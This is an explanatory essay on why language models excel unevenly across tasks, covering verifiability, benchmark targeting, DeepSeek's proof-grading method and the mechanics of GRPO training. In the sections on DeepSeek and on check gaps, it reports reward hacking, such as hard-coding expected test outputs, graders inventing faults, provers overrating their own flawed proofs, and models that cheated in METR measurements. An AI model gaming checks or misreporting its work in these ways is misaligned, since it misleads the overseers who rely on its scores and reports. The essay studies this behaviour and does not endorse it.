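# Verifiability, benchmark targeting and commercial priorities as explanations of where AI models excel

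## The claim that training targets decide where models excel

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then answer questions, write programs and operate software. They do some tasks far better than others, and how hard a task is for people often doesn't predict how well a model will do it. A newsletter writer who signs as Alberto reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model of that name, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, was "effectively saturating" FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. This means its score was so near the maximum that the test had little left to measure. In October, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) that the same model got 53.6% on 522 questions about photographs and video clips that people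 answer by intuition, such as whether a car will fit through the gap between two parked ones or who in a room holds the unspoken authority. People got 93.1% right. GPT-6 Astra's score was the best among 25 models, and the median was 30.9%.

This unevenness is usually called "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* credits the phrase to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. In 2024 he wrote that in the human brain, unlike in language models, knowledge and problem-solving abilities correlate closely and improve together from birth to adulthood. A more neutral term is "capability profile", which means the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task.

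Models' strengths and weaknesses change quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasted a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model scored 50.1% and people scored 90.1%. By late November, the programmer Simon Willison thought the leading models of the second half of the year were much better at visual reasoning than their predecessors (*Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, 2026). Scores also depend on the software around a model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar abstract environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter specific to its provider and 62.7% with the neutral set-up, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. So some apparent weaknesses come from how a model is connected to its task.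 A theory of where models excel has to allow for this, and has to predict which gaps will close as well as explain where they are today.

There are three explanations for why AI models are better at some tasks than others. According to the selection account, the main reason is which tasks developers chose to train for. According to the difficulty account, it is how hard the tasks are for current learning methods, however much effort developers make. According to the general-capability view, a single underlying ability raises performance on nearly all tasks, and the unevenness between tasks is a smaller effect.

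### How developers train and test a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model guesses the next word in a text, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. Bhatia wrote each scrambled board and its solution as one long sentence in a language of 17 symbols, then set out to train a model to imitate such sentences. Guessing the next symbol amounts to choosing the next move. Pretraining on ordinary text applies the same method to everything people write about. It produces a base model, whose abilities depend heavily on what the data contained.

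All later training is post-training. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists its stages in the order developers adopted them. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. For a chat assistant, the score usually came from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a standard further stage in 2025. Its scores come from a verifier, a procedure such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker that needs no human judge.

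Karpathy attributes most of the progress of 2025 to much longer training in that last stage, reinforcement learning, while models stayed about the same size. On his reading, the imitation and preference stages were short, whereas an objective reward permits far longer training. Developers found that this training improved ability a lot for the money, and they gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining. He argues that imitation could not have replaced it, because nobody knows in advance which chain of intermediate steps and recoveries will suit a given model, so the model has to find one by trying. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, and he gives no breakdown of the gains by stage.

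A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they launch a model, and customers and journalists read them.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these facts about training suggest an argument for the selection account:

1. Developers can apply reinforcement learning to any task that has a cheap automatic check.
2. Such training produces large gains on the tasks it covers.
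3. The gains spread only partly to other tasks.
4. Developers choose which tasks to cover, and they choose largely by benchmark and by commercial value.

Therefore a model's profile follows its developers' choices.

The argument depends on the premise about spreading more than it seems to. If practice at mathematics and code improved everything else equally, developers could choose narrow targets and still end up with an even profile. The general-capability view would then be right about the outcome, even though selection had steered every training run. The opposite extreme, in which gains don't spread at all, is just as hard to believe, since people get useful answers every day to questions nobody trained for. The argument therefore requires partial spreading, and how much is a question for experiment.

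Whether a task is easy to check depends largely on the task itself. A program can run code against tests, but no comparable program can tell whether a condolence letter is any good. If models are worse at letters than at code for that reason, defenders of the difficulty account can fairly cite this as support, because being hard to check is one way of being hard for current learning methods. Only the selection account claims that, among the tasks developers could train, models do better on the ones developers chose. Writers on the subject often discuss both explanations under the heading of verifiability and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

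### Karpathy's successive versions

Karpathy is the best-known proponent of the argument, which he developed in parts. His November 2025 essay *Verifiability* contains the premises about checking, gains and spreading, but not the one about choice. It argues that someone forecasting around 1980 which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a programmer could specify the work as exact rules, as with bookkeeping or typing. For neural networks, the better question is whether a program can verify the result, because then a model can practise by starting afresh, making many attempts and receiving automatic rewards. Other tasks have to rely on imitation, which he thinks weaker, or on generalisation, "fingers crossed". He listed mathematics and code among the tasks where models improve quickly, and creative and strategic work among those where progress lags, along with tasks that combine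 real-world knowledge, context and common sense. The researcher Jason Wei had made a similar forecast earlier in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, where he expected a "jagged edge of intelligence" with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks.

Karpathy's year in review, published a month after the essay, added benchmarks to the argument. A benchmark needs a scoring rule, so it is nearly always a verifiable task, which makes it convenient for training as well as testing. According to Karpathy, teams at the laboratories build training environments similar to popular benchmarks, and models then improve on the tasks those environments cover. He had lost trust in benchmarks for this reason. The mechanism is plausible, but he named no laboratory or model.

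Commercial value became part of the argument in April 2026, when Karpathy gave two reasons for the strides in programming and security work. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that these fields offer explicit rewards, such as whether the tests pass, and that they are worth more to business customers, so that "the biggest fraction of the team is focused on improving them". He contrasted this work with ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbled simple questions while OpenAI's paid Codex model could restructure an entire code base. Voice mode was a poor choice for the contrast because, as Willison pointed out, it then ran on a much older and weaker model. A comparison between two different models is little evidence of where either one excels, though it is some evidence of which product a company keeps up to date. OpenAI replaced the voice model in July (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Live*).

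Karpathy returned to the subject on 20 April at AI Ascent (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). In the transcript (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he explains the puzzle by some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He supposed that many tasks a program could check never enter the training mix because skill at them is not useful enough. His example was chess. Models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Karpathy attributed to somebody at OpenAI deciding to put a huge amount of chess data into pretraining, though many people took it for general progress. If he is right, the case supports the premise about choice fairly well, but not the premises about reinforcement learning, since the model would have learned chess by imitating recorded games. However, he was recalling something he had read on the internet, and there is no version of GPT-4 trained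 without the chess data for comparison.

In the talk he gave a better contrasting example than voice mode. He said that the most advanced models, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, will advise walking, although the car has to get there too. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports a test by the company Opper in which 42 of 53 models gave that answer on a single run. It also reports a preprint by Yubo Li and colleagues, who found that in six open-source models the distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the purpose of the trip. A selection theorist will attribute the mistake to the fact that no developer trains for errands. The measurement fits the difficulty account equally well, if learning from text tends to produce shortcuts such as judging by distance alone. IBM Think put part of the blame on the ambiguity of the question.

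Ten days after the event, Karpathy (2026) restated the point more bluntly on X, writing that revenue and market size dictate what the leading laboratories put into their reinforcement learning. He added that he was "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation. That reservation is usually missing from a formula that now circulates under his name, in which a spike in capability roughly equals verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. The formula comes from *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), and he notes at the top of that page that a language model wrote the summary and cleaned up the transcript, so the formula should not count as his considered view. It also isn't a very good formula. Because the factors are multiplied, a zero in any of them eliminates the spike, so a checkable task with no market value could never become a strength, however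 much a developer trained for it. And if economic value works by attracting training attention, as Karpathy claims in the April post, the formula counts the same cause twice.

The edited transcript on the same page does contain Karpathy's clearest statement that what laboratories choose to train for matters more than how difficult a task is. Asked whether human taste would keep its value, he complained that models write bloated, awkward code and fail when he asks them to simplify it. He thought this was because training probably doesn't reward elegance, and said nothing fundamental prevented the laboratories from fixing it, though they hadn't done so yet. He also held that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, which a panel of models could judge.

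He knew the industry well but made these statements from outside it, while running his own education company. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team later, in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

### The two rival explanations

Humanity's Sixth Sense, from Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian, attributes models' errors to the difficulty of the task. Of more than 8,500 wrong answers sorted by cause, 94% involved missing something visible in the picture, and only 5% came from faulty logic. Longer reasoning, averaging about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) per answer, didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Cropping the images to direct the model's attention had very little effect. Scale Labs concluded that longer reasoning cannot make up for the architectural limits of the underlying vision.

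That goes a step beyond the data. Sorting the errors shows that the failure is in perception, and the other two trials show that two low-effort remedies don't work. None of this shows what would happen if a developer spent a year on reinforcement learning with scenes like these, which perhaps nobody has tried.

Robots raise the same problem. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a November 2026 test in which nine models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid. The winner, GPT-6.2 Astra, played a toy piano perfectly, but the models had trouble with grasping. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they racked five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials. Although the models came from three competing companies, their shared failure does not show that grasping is hard. Competing companies pursue the same customers and benchmarks, so they could easily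 overlook the same skills.

This robot test can also support the general-capability view. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1. These are language models, and the benchmark was brand new. If their makers did no special training in robot control, then general improvement carried over to it. That would fit with some statistical studies, which suggest that a single dimension explains most of the differences between models. However, outsiders do not know what the training covered.

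A result about flawed problems is evidence against a single underlying ability. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, which 64 mathematicians wrote from scratch. It has 340 graduate- and research-level problems, plus 99 that contain a contradiction or lack an assumption, where a model earns credit only by naming the flaw. No model reached 50% on the flawed problems. The best was GLM-5, an openly downloadable model, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The number of problems solved rose almost linearly with model size and reasoning length, but the number of flaws caught did not rise in the same way. The benchmark's makers call catching flaws an optimisation target that current models "do not directly address", which fits the selection account. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so the scores may be out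 of date.

Models' uneven performance within mathematics is also a difficulty for the selection account. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. He found the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because models that fast would then be producing far more results. He could not clearly classify the problems that suit them, and he rejected the easy suggestion that they are merely good at finding counterexamples. Mathematics is about as checkable as any subject and developers have trained for it heavily, so the unevenness must come either from finer choices of training material than anyone outside the laboratories can see, or from the problems themselves.

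### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations can fit a list of models' present strengths and weaknesses, so the useful cases are tasks that rank high on one of checkability, commercial value and past training effort but low on another.

| Kind of task | Selection account | Difficulty account | General-capability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable but neglected, such as spotting flawed problems | Weak now; improves sharply once a developer trains for it | Strong already if the task is easy to learn; if not, training helps little | Improves with each stronger model, without special training |
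| Valued but hard to check, such as giving good advice | Lags behind code; catches up as developers pay for substitutes for an automatic check | Lags for as long as learning methods lack a good signal, whatever the spending | Keeps rough pace with code and mathematics |
| Targeted for years | Among the model's greatest strengths | Strong in some cases, stubbornly weak in others | Little better than comparable tasks that nobody targeted |

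The predictions for checkable but neglected tasks are the easiest to test, because a researcher can supply the missing training and measure the result. For valued tasks that are hard to check, the evidence will come mostly from the companies' own products. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi found, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but has great trouble working out what its user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that there was more work to do on making the new models "nice to work with" and said the company would prioritise this in upcoming releases. If the selection account is right, this change of priority should make the next models nicer to work with, whereas on the difficulty account OpenAI could spend heavily on it and see little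 change.

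## What makes a task checkable by machine

The argument for the selection account begins with tasks that have a cheap automatic check, so a good deal depends on what counts as one. Wei gave the fullest definition in July 2025. He starts from what he calls the asymmetry of verification: some tasks take far less work to check than to do. From this he derives a "verifier's law". The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A task is verifiable, in his sense, to the extent that it meets five conditions:

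1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checks: it takes a few seconds to check a solution.
3. Many checks at once: a developer can check a large number of solutions in parallel.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Graded reward: it is easy to rank solutions to the same problem from better to worse, and not only to sort right from wrong.

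Wei reasons that a neural network learns through many small adjustments, each of which needs a score to guide it. Fast, parallel checks allow more adjustments, and accurate, graded checks give each adjustment more information. He notes that most benchmarks do not meet the condition of graded reward, but averaging right-or-wrong marks over many examples can make up for this.

Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular. His sample therefore contains hardly any tasks that are difficult to check, so it can't show that AI progresses more slowly on them. The prediction about solvable tasks is also hard to refute, since a defender can always say that an unsolved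 task was impossible. Wei did add a rough deadline. He believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. His example is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size, a problem that Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

Karpathy's requirements that practice be resettable, efficient and rewardable overlap with Wei's list. Efficiency is much the same as Wei's requirement that checks be fast and parallel. Resetting isn't on Wei's list, perhaps because a written question can be presented again without resetting anything. The requirement does restrict robots, which can break the objects they practise on. Karpathy requires only that the reward be automatic, whereas Wei also requires it to be accurate.

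### Five tasks measured against the definition

Sudoku easily meets the definition. A player may have to try many candidates, but a program can check a finished grid against the rules at once. Wei gives the sum of two 900-digit numbers as an example of near-symmetry, because checking the sum takes about as much work as adding the numbers again. Yet a computer does that addition instantly, so the sum meets the first four conditions as well as sudoku does. Developers therefore need a check that takes little work in absolute terms, even if it is no easier than solving the task. The asymmetry matters only where the task itself takes a lot of work.

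Wei's next example is a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write, though any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Human checking is still far too slow for a training run with a great many attempts. A program can click through the site instead, if somebody first specifies what each button should do. A layperson would also miss some problems, since a site that works for one visitor may crash under a million or leak their passwords.

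The statements in a factual essay are either true or false, but checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. Sometimes hardly anyone can check them. O'Reilly describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia and found many subtle errors that only he would have noticed. A scientific hypothesis can be even harder to check. It takes one line to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to establish whether the diet is good for a whole population, and differences in people's habits and health would make the result noisy.

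The essay and the diet both have objective answers, so objectivity alone doesn't make a task verifiable. Economists make a similar distinction. *What Info Is Verifiable?* uses the examples of whether it will rain in your city tomorrow and whether you will feel discouraged. You can insure yourself against rain but not against discouragement, because a court can enforce a contract only if it refers to something the court can establish. Similarly, an automatic reward can depend only on something that can be checked automatically.

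A task can be easy to check but hard to solve. In O'Reilly's example, an ordinary computer would need years to find the prime factors of a number with around 600 digits, but multiplying the factors to check the answer is trivial. The difficulty account could still explain why models fail at tasks like this, because a perfect check doesn't help a model that never finds a correct answer.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

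Checking work can be harder than producing it, the online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues. For example, anybody can write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes and doesn't run forever, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program halts (Scientific American, *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?*). Many people nonetheless believe that checking is generally easier, and that they can therefore hand work to AI and inspect what comes back. The post traces this belief to P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the conjecture implies that some of them are hard to solve. The post points out that this supports the belief only for problems that are easy to check.

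Commenters replied that it is unfair to compare writing one program of your own choosing with judging every program that anyone could write. A checker who receives a puzzling program can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts, or for a proof. One commenter added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it.

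One reply was that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If an adversary is searching for a case that will fool the checker, the checker has to be right about every possible input, because a single failure is enough. This is why it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. The other side conceded this about arbitrary software but pointed out that once someone has found a vulnerability, it is usually easy to confirm that it is real, so one AI system could look for faults in another's work. Another participant objected that this doesn't establish that no faults remain.

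One commenter suggested that the two sides were defending separate claims: that it is harder to do something for all inputs than for one, and that it is harder to spot a noteworthy example than to confirm it. Both are probably true. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato also give formal support for the ordinary intuition. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, they conclude that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone supplies.

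Training can work like an adversary against a verifier even when the model intends no deception. If some kind of wrong answer passes the check, the model may well come upon it and learn to repeat it. A verifier that marks ordinary answers correctly 99 times in 100 can therefore do much worse on the answers that training produces.

### Making a task checkable

Wei observed that people can also make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work beforehand. The simplest way is to write an answer key. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key privileged information, meaning that the checker has it and the model doesn't. Without the key, checking the final answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, because the checker would have to work through the derivation. The key is available only during training, so developers are relying on the skill to carry over to new problems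 without one. For some tasks, a key can't list every correct answer. Wei's example is a request to name a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous players would help but would omit many correct names.

A test suite is the equivalent of an answer key for programs. It runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right ones. Running good tests takes seconds, while checking code by reading it is tedious. But tests cover only some inputs. The newsletter Computer Things connects this limit to Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result and says that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what programs do. In a narrow domain a complete check may be possible, though it takes much more effort. The tests can also be wrong, as they are in some well-known coding benchmarks. A model can easily write tests from a plain-language instruction, but if it misunderstands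 the instruction, its tests may contain the same mistake.

A formal proof gives a much stronger guarantee than a test suite, which checks only a sample of cases. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write out a mathematical proof so that a computer can check every step. They can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", so a count of zero means that they left no gaps. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten solutions in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz reported that the "sorry" count was zero. Lean can't check whether the statement it is given means the same as the theorem that the author had in mind.

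### How DeepSeek trained a proof grader

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which is much harder for a program to mark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the mathematician Terence Tao thought in June 2025 that this would hold up training for the International Mathematical Olympiad, since "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". An answer key helps little because many proof problems have no final number to compare, and a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning.

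The Chinese company DeepSeek got round the problem by training a model to do the grading. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the method, which went roughly as follows:

1. **Collecting grades from experts.** The team took 17,503 proof problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.
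2. **Training the grader.** A second model learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so a grader that was off by 0.5 earned half the reward.
3. **Checking the grader.** A grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing faults that weren't there. The experts therefore scored the grader's analyses too, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the grader's reward by this judgement made invented faults costly. The average quality of the analyses, as the meta-verifier rated them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.
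4. **Training the prover.** The grader then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. When this model had to assess its own work, it tended to call a proof correct even if the grader could easily see faults. The team responded by giving the proof a weight of 0.76 in the reward and the self-assessment 0.24. A model with a worthless proof could earn 0.24 by describing the faults accurately, and nothing if it claimed the proof was perfect.
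5. **Replacing the experts.** Better provers wrote proofs with subtler errors, so the grader needed new examples to learn from. It analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no real fault turned up, it received 1. The team discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading completely.

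For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues also report that it beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems of their own. That comparison is weaker evidence because DeepSeek's grader, which had also supplied the model's reward in training, did the marking.

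This result changes the argument for the selection account, whose first premise is that a task either has an easy check or lacks one. Proofs in ordinary language gained one because a company paid mathematicians to grade some proofs and used computing power to grade the rest. Developers therefore have some choice over which tasks become checkable, as well as which checkable tasks they train for. A defender of the difficulty account can reply that proofs were a favourable case, because mathematicians largely agree on what a valid proof is. DeepSeek's grader worked from a rubric, a list of written criteria, and developers also use rubrics for work on which experts agree much less.

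### The 722 manuscripts

By October 2026, models were producing proofs faster than mathematicians could check them. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Nearly every result came from one AI agent answering one prompt (The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*).

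About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had Lean proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that some of the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026)). A wrong sign, which a proof checker would normally catch, had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

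Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the results that had no Lean proof, which were more than half of the total. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He said it would take time for mathematicians to accept the results.

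Mathematics is less uniformly checkable than people often assume. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that competition problems have known answers, while open research questions are harder and slower to verify. Even a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or that the question was important (Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*). It also doesn't make the argument understandable. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't follow the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

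### Where a check and its task come apart

A verifier can work correctly and still check something other than what people care about. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a celebrated question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, Lean correctly verified one proof while mathematicians were trying to read the other.

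METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar gap in software. It studied code by AI agents that passed automatic tests but that a project's maintainers would not accept into the shared code. Tests measure how a program behaves on the inputs someone thought to include. Maintainers also care whether other programmers can understand and extend the code, because they have to maintain it afterwards. A model rewarded only for passing tests gets no reward for making its code easy to understand and extend.

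In these cases the check is incomplete. Reward hacking is a further problem, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure. For instance, if a test suite tries only a few inputs, a program can pass by storing the expected outputs for those inputs instead of computing them. Wei's condition of low noise doesn't rule this out, because a check can correlate closely with quality across ordinary answers and still have a gap that a model learns to exploit in training. Developers can close the gaps they know about, as DeepSeek did with its meta-verifier, but more training also gives a model more opportunities to find the others.

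Cheating also makes it harder to measure how good a model is. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, so a capability profile based on automatic scores can depend heavily on which successes the evaluator accepts as real.

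## How reinforcement learning turns an automatic check into a skill

A verifier only produces a score, so developers also need a training algorithm that turns scores into changes to the model. A popular one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The "policy" is the model's rule for choosing its next token, and "group relative" means the algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same question.

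### One training step, worked through

GRPO repeats four operations:

1. The model answers the same question several times. It picks its tokens partly by chance, so the answers differ.
2. The verifier scores each answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm standardises the scores. It subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage: A = (score − average) / standard deviation.
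4. The algorithm makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. A larger advantage means a stronger push.

The algorithm also limits how far one update can move a token's probability. DeepSeek's version penalizes the model for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose that two of eight answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives these values:

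| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. But if all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant of the algorithm that avoids this by keeping only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

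All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training doesn't distinguish the good steps in an answer from the bad ones. If a model makes a mistake and then reaches the right number by luck, training reinforces the mistake too. The method relies on many attempts, over which helpful steps should appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

The model's success rate affects how often a group contains something to learn from. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That chance is about 90% when p is 25%, but under 1% when p is 0.1%. At the lower rate, a developer would have to generate about 125 groups, or 1,000 answers, to expect one success.

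### From Tülu 3 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tulu 3*. They used the usual procedure for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model with a verifier. They acknowledged that others had already done this for mathematics alone, and they extended it to other checkable tasks, such as following instructions when a program can check compliance. They used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, so RLVR doesn't depend on GRPO.

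The best-known demonstration followed in January 2025, when DeepSeek described R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1*. This model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without first imitating example answers. Its rewards came from fixed rules. One compared the final answer with a key or ran the model's code against test cases, and another rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

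The model gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. According to the current version of DeepSeek's account, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Accounts from early 2025, such as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), give 71.0% for a single attempt. The answers also grew much longer, and the model increasingly rechecked its own steps, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

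R1-Zero is strong evidence for the selection account's second premise, that training against a check produces large gains on the tasks it covers, because the model had no other post-training that could explain its improvement. Smaller projects have often done worse, which shows that a check doesn't guarantee a large gain, even in mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several attempts to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. OpenRS's developers had reported gains of 10–15%, but the re-evaluation found no statistically significant improvement. Two other models improved modestly on AIME 2024 without a significant gain on AIME 2025, a sign of overfitting to the familiar test. Only one, DeepScaleR, showed robust gains across benchmarks.

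### New ability or greater reliability

A model that gets a problem right once in 50 attempts can already solve it, in a sense. If training raises this to 40 in 50, the model has become more reliable, but researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it has learned anything new. They mostly use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

For a single problem with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

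pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. With four answers of which one is right, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Training can make a model much better at pass@1 but worse at pass@k for large k. On a two-problem test, for example, a base model might solve one problem 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve a problem that the base model occasionally solved.

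Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue's team showed trained models doing better when k is small but base models catching up as k grows. Yue's team concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find solutions it could already reach. A year earlier, DeepSeek had similarly found in *DeepSeekMath* that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the model's majority answer but not its pass@k. DeepSeek suggested that training had promoted correct answers already among the model's candidates, perhaps partly because training had used only questions from the previous stage and a simple way of sampling answers.

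*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, which was tested on 120 AIME math problems with 512 attempts each. Training raised pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, from 10.3% to 19.8%. At 256 attempts, the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

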